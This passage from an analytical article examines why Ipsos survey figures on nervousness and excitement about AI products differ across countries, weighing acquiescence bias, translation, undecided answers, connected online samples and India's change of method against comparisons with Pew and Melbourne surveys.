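The Ipsos statement doesn't specify how nervous people are, what worries them or which products they mean. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific risks in the Melbourne survey, concern varied by risk, with 85% of respondents at least moderately concerned about cybersecurity, 80% about job loss and 68% about bias or unfair treatment. They also gave each respondent a randomly chosen description of AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring before asking questions about it. In Ipsos' survey, two countries could differ on nervousness because people there have different products in mind.

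### The pull towards agreeing

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, 1981) describes an American experiment in which about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a second random group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. When interviewers asked a third group which of the two was more to blame, about 46% chose individuals.

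Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, also varies between countries. Timothy Johnson and colleagues compared 19 countries in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (2005) and found less acquiescence in more individualistic ones. Most Asian countries usually rank as less individualistic than the English-speaking countries, so acquiescence could raise both the nervous and the excited shares in Asia.

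One way to test this is to subtract the nervous share from the excited share. If acquiescence adds the same number of points, a, to both, it cancels out:

(excited + a) − (nervous + a) = excited − nervous

The 2026 national figures in Ipsos (2026) give a result of +43 in China, +34 in South Korea, +33 in Indonesia, +18 in Malaysia, +16 in India, Japan and Thailand, and +3 in Singapore. In the English-speaking countries, the result is −20 in Ireland, −25 in New Zealand, −31 in Australia and the United States, −33 in Great Britain and −41 in Canada. The two groups don't overlap, and their averages are more than 50 points apart.

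Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, doesn't raise every figure equally, because it can only change the answers of people who would otherwise not have agreed. Suppose a quarter of those people agree anyway. In a country where 60% are excited and 40% are nervous, the survey would then show 70% and 55%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15. This narrows the gap but never reverses it, so excitement's lead over nervousness in Asian countries could be larger than the survey shows.

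Acquiescence alone also seems unlikely to explain the 36.5-point gap in excitement in 2026. It would have to inflate agreement among Asian respondents by about 36 points, and subtracting the same amount from the share who said they were nervous would leave only 12%.

Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share does not correct for a poor translation, an unrepresentative sample, or people agreeing more readily with pleasant statements than with unpleasant ones. If people in some countries feel they ought to sound positive about technology, their excited share goes up and their nervous share may go down. The result also doesn't show how many people are nervous. India and Japan both come out at +16, although 63% of Indians say they are nervous and only 31% of Japanese do. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, may well account for part of that difference, but it is a poor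 explanation for the high nervous share in English-speaking countries, where the tendency is probably weaker.

### Translation

The Spanish edition of the 2026 results gives the two statements as "me ponen nervioso" and "me entusiasman". The first is close to the English, but the second is nearer to "fill me with enthusiasm", which is a little warmer than "make me excited". Elsewhere in the report, Ipsos uses "emocionado" for the same feeling.

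That choice of words can't explain much of the variation in excitement. In 2026 the excited share was 43% in Argentina, 47% in Spain and Chile, 63% in Mexico and Colombia, and 65% in Peru, a range of 22 points, although people in all six countries probably read much the same Spanish.

The wording may be a larger problem for Japan. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), an English summary of Ipsos' Japanese press release, reports that 31% feel "anxious". If the Japanese questionnaire used a word closer to "anxious" than to "nervous", fewer people might agree with it, because "anxious" suggests a stronger feeling. But the summary is a translation of a press release, so the difference may come from the translation.

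Gillespie and colleagues guarded against changes in meaning by having one translator translate the questions into each language and another translate them back into English. Ipsos does not mention a similar check in its methodology notes.

### People who take neither side

Japan also has an unusually large share of people who neither agree nor disagree that AI products make them nervous, though that share has fallen since 2024.

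| Japan | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither | Nervous share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25% | 54% | 21% | 32% |
| 2025 | 29% | 54% | 17% | 35% |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 14% | 36% |

The share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose by six points in two years, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. On balance, the rise reflects a real change in opinion among people who had previously taken neither side, rather than among those who had disagreed.

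Even among people who took a side, Japan's 36% in 2026 was the second lowest of the 32 countries, after Israel, so undecided answers do not explain why its figure is so low.

### Who is in the sample

Ipsos says its 2026 samples in 15 countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and that the results reflect the more "connected" segment of that population. The 15 are Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye. They include six of the eight Asian countries (all except Japan and South Korea) but only one of the six English-speaking countries (Ireland).

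This probably exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education and people who use the internet less often tend to be more concerned about AI, and samples of connected people miss them. The effect should be stronger for excitement than for nervousness. In the 2023 Ipsos averages, the share of people who were excited was 12 points higher among those with higher education than among those with lower education, but the share who were nervous was only three points higher.

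Weighting corrects only part of this problem. The people over 60 on an online panel are all internet users, and giving them more weight does not make them resemble people their age who are rarely online. In Greece, Pew found that 52% of people who go online several times a day or less were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. A Greek panel made up entirely of people who are online almost constantly could match the census on age and sex and still give far too low a figure for concern.

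A pollster can also weight by internet use, as Pew does for its American panel, but this only works if the sample includes some people who are seldom online. Pew also weights by religion, party, volunteering and past voting. It recruits its panel at random, but after refusals and dropouts at each stage, the cumulative response rate for its June 2025 American survey was 3%, so it still relies heavily on weighting.

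The people missing from Ipsos' sample could change the figures for Indonesia a lot. In the 2026 sample, 76% were excited and 43% nervous. Pew found in 2025 that only 54% of Indonesian adults had heard or read anything about AI. If those adults answered as Ipsos' respondents did and nobody else agreed with either statement, 41% of all Indonesian adults would be excited, slightly below Ireland's figure, and 23% would be nervous. This is an extreme case, since people who know little about AI often still give an opinion when asked.

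### India's sudden rise

India had the largest increase in nervousness of any country between 2024 and 2025, from 51% to 65%, and Stanford HAI highlighted it in its chapter on public opinion. A change in how Ipsos interviewed people could explain the increase. In 2023 Ipsos interviewed people online everywhere except India, where, according to MediaNews4U, it interviewed 1,800 of 2,200 people face to face.

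However, the method did not change in 2025. Ipsos describes its 2024 and 2025 Indian samples in the same words, as about 1,800 face-to-face and 400 online interviews drawn from the better-off classes in cities and towns. Chance is not a good explanation either. By Ipsos' usual formula, the margin of error for a change between two samples of 2,200 is about 3.4 points.

| India | Main method | Nervous | Not nervous | Neither | Excited |
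|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Face to face | 58% | – | – | 66% |
| 2024 | Face to face | 51% | 31% | 18% | 63% |
| 2025 | Face to face | 65% | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| 2026 | Online | 63% | 33% | 4% | 79% |

Part of the increase came from a fall in the number of people who took neither side. Among those who took a side, the nervous share rose 10 points, from 62% to 72%, compared with 14 points among all respondents. The 2024 figure was also unusually low, and the rise from 2023 is only seven points.

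Agreement among Indians also rose by two to six points on six other statements, including that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and that AI companies will protect personal data. A general shift towards agreeing could therefore explain a few points of the rise in nervousness, but not most of it. Indians probably did become more nervous, but by less than the 14 points recorded.

In 2026 Ipsos changed its method in India, interviewing about 1,000 people on its online platform and adding the country to its list of connected samples. This change may be why the 2026 report gives no earlier Indian figures for nervousness or excitement, although it does give them for some other statements, such as having a good understanding of AI.

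The switch in India is a rough test of how a connected sample affects the results. Excitement rose by 14 points, from 65% to 79%, while nervousness fell by two. In the 28 other countries surveyed in both waves, excitement changed by no more than eight points. Most of India's increase probably reflects who was in the sample, though some of it may be genuine, and people may answer differently when no interviewer is present.

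If all six connected Asian samples overstated excitement by 14 points, the Asian average in 2026 would fall from 71% to about 60%, still well above the 34.5% in the English-speaking countries. The true correction could be larger in India or Indonesia, because even the face-to-face Indian sample left out rural areas. It is probably smaller in Singapore, which has no rural areas.

### The same countries in other surveys

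Pew's 2025 survey differs from Ipsos' in both sampling and wording. Its samples were nationally representative. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, and used randomly recruited panels in Australia and the United States. It first told people that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, then asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, a question it asks every year in the United States. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

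The Melbourne survey is closer to Ipsos' in method. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each. Half had a university education, so the survey shares some of Ipsos' problems with samples that overrepresent connected people. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated, but that the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

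| Country | Ipsos 2025: nervous | Ipsos 2025: excited | Pew 2025: more concerned | Pew 2025: more excited | Melbourne: benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 38% | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Canada | 64% | 31% | 45% | 9% | 32% |
| Australia | 67% | 40% | 49% | 13% | 30% |
| Britain | 61% | 37% | 39% | 13% | 37% |
| Italy | 44% | 49% | 50% | 12% | 41% |
| Brazil | 46% | 57% | 48% | 10% | 44% |
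| Germany | 46% | 45% | 29% | 17% | 37% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 19% | 16% | 55% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 80% | 32% | 14% | – |
| Japan | 29% | 46% | 28% | 16% | 41% |
| South Korea | 40% | 69% | 16% | 22% | 49% |

Across the 21 countries that both Ipsos and Pew surveyed in 2025, the correlation between Ipsos' nervous share and Pew's concerned share is only +0.27, which could easily be chance. Without India it rises to +0.46. Pew's concerned share correlates more strongly with Ipsos' excited share, at −0.51. A country where many people are "more concerned than excited" is therefore at least as likely to have low excitement as high nervousness.

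The two surveys disagree most clearly on Italy and Brazil. Both countries are among the five most concerned in Pew's survey but were below average for nervousness in Ipsos'. In Brazil, sampling could explain the difference. Ipsos' sample there represents the more connected part of the population, and Pew found that 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, against 32% of those under 35. Ipsos considers its Italian sample representative, so the difference between the surveys' questions is a likelier cause there. Italians may be fairly relaxed about AI products and still dislike the prospect of more AI in their lives.

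India shows the opposite pattern, probably because of sampling as well as because many Indians feel both emotions. In Pew's survey, 39% of Indians were equally concerned and excited, but 26% gave no answer. More than a third had heard nothing about AI, and Ipsos' urban sample probably contains far fewer such people.

The contrast between Asian and English-speaking countries also appears in both of the other surveys. In Pew's, excitement is higher relative to concern in all four Asian countries than in any of the four English-speaking ones. In the Melbourne survey, the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks ranges from 41% to 69% in the five Asian countries and from 30% to 37% in the six English-speaking ones.

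Pew's results give much less support than Ipsos' do to the idea that Asians are enthusiastic about AI. In Ipsos' survey, excitement is well ahead of nervousness in Indonesia and Japan, but in Pew's, about twice as many people in each country are mainly concerned as mainly excited. South Korea and Israel are the only countries where Pew found more people mainly excited than mainly concerned, and both lean towards excitement in Ipsos' data too. Israel had the lowest nervous share of any country in Ipsos' 2026 wave, at 30%.

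Concern in the United States, Canada and Australia also remains high when the question changes, but these countries stand out less than in Ipsos' figures. Pew found similar levels of concern in Italy, Brazil and Greece, and the Melbourne survey found the Dutch, Swedes, Finns and French about as doubtful of AI's benefits as people in English-speaking countries.

The Melbourne results support another pattern in the Ipsos data, that hopes for AI differ more between countries than fears do. Concern about risks averaged 79% in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones, but only 38% of people in advanced economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 50% in emerging ones.

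The Melbourne team's surveys also support the rise in nervousness over time, but not Ipsos' finding that opinion of AI's benefits did not worsen. In the 17 countries the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who were at least moderately worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, as large an increase as Ipsos recorded between 2021 and 2023. Over the same two years, the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 50% to 41%. Ipsos asks whether AI products have more benefits than "drawbacks", and a slightly larger share agreed in 2024 than in 2021. The difference may come from the countries or the samples, but "risks" also prompts people to think about what could go wrong in future, while "drawbacks" sounds more like a complaint about a product they already use.
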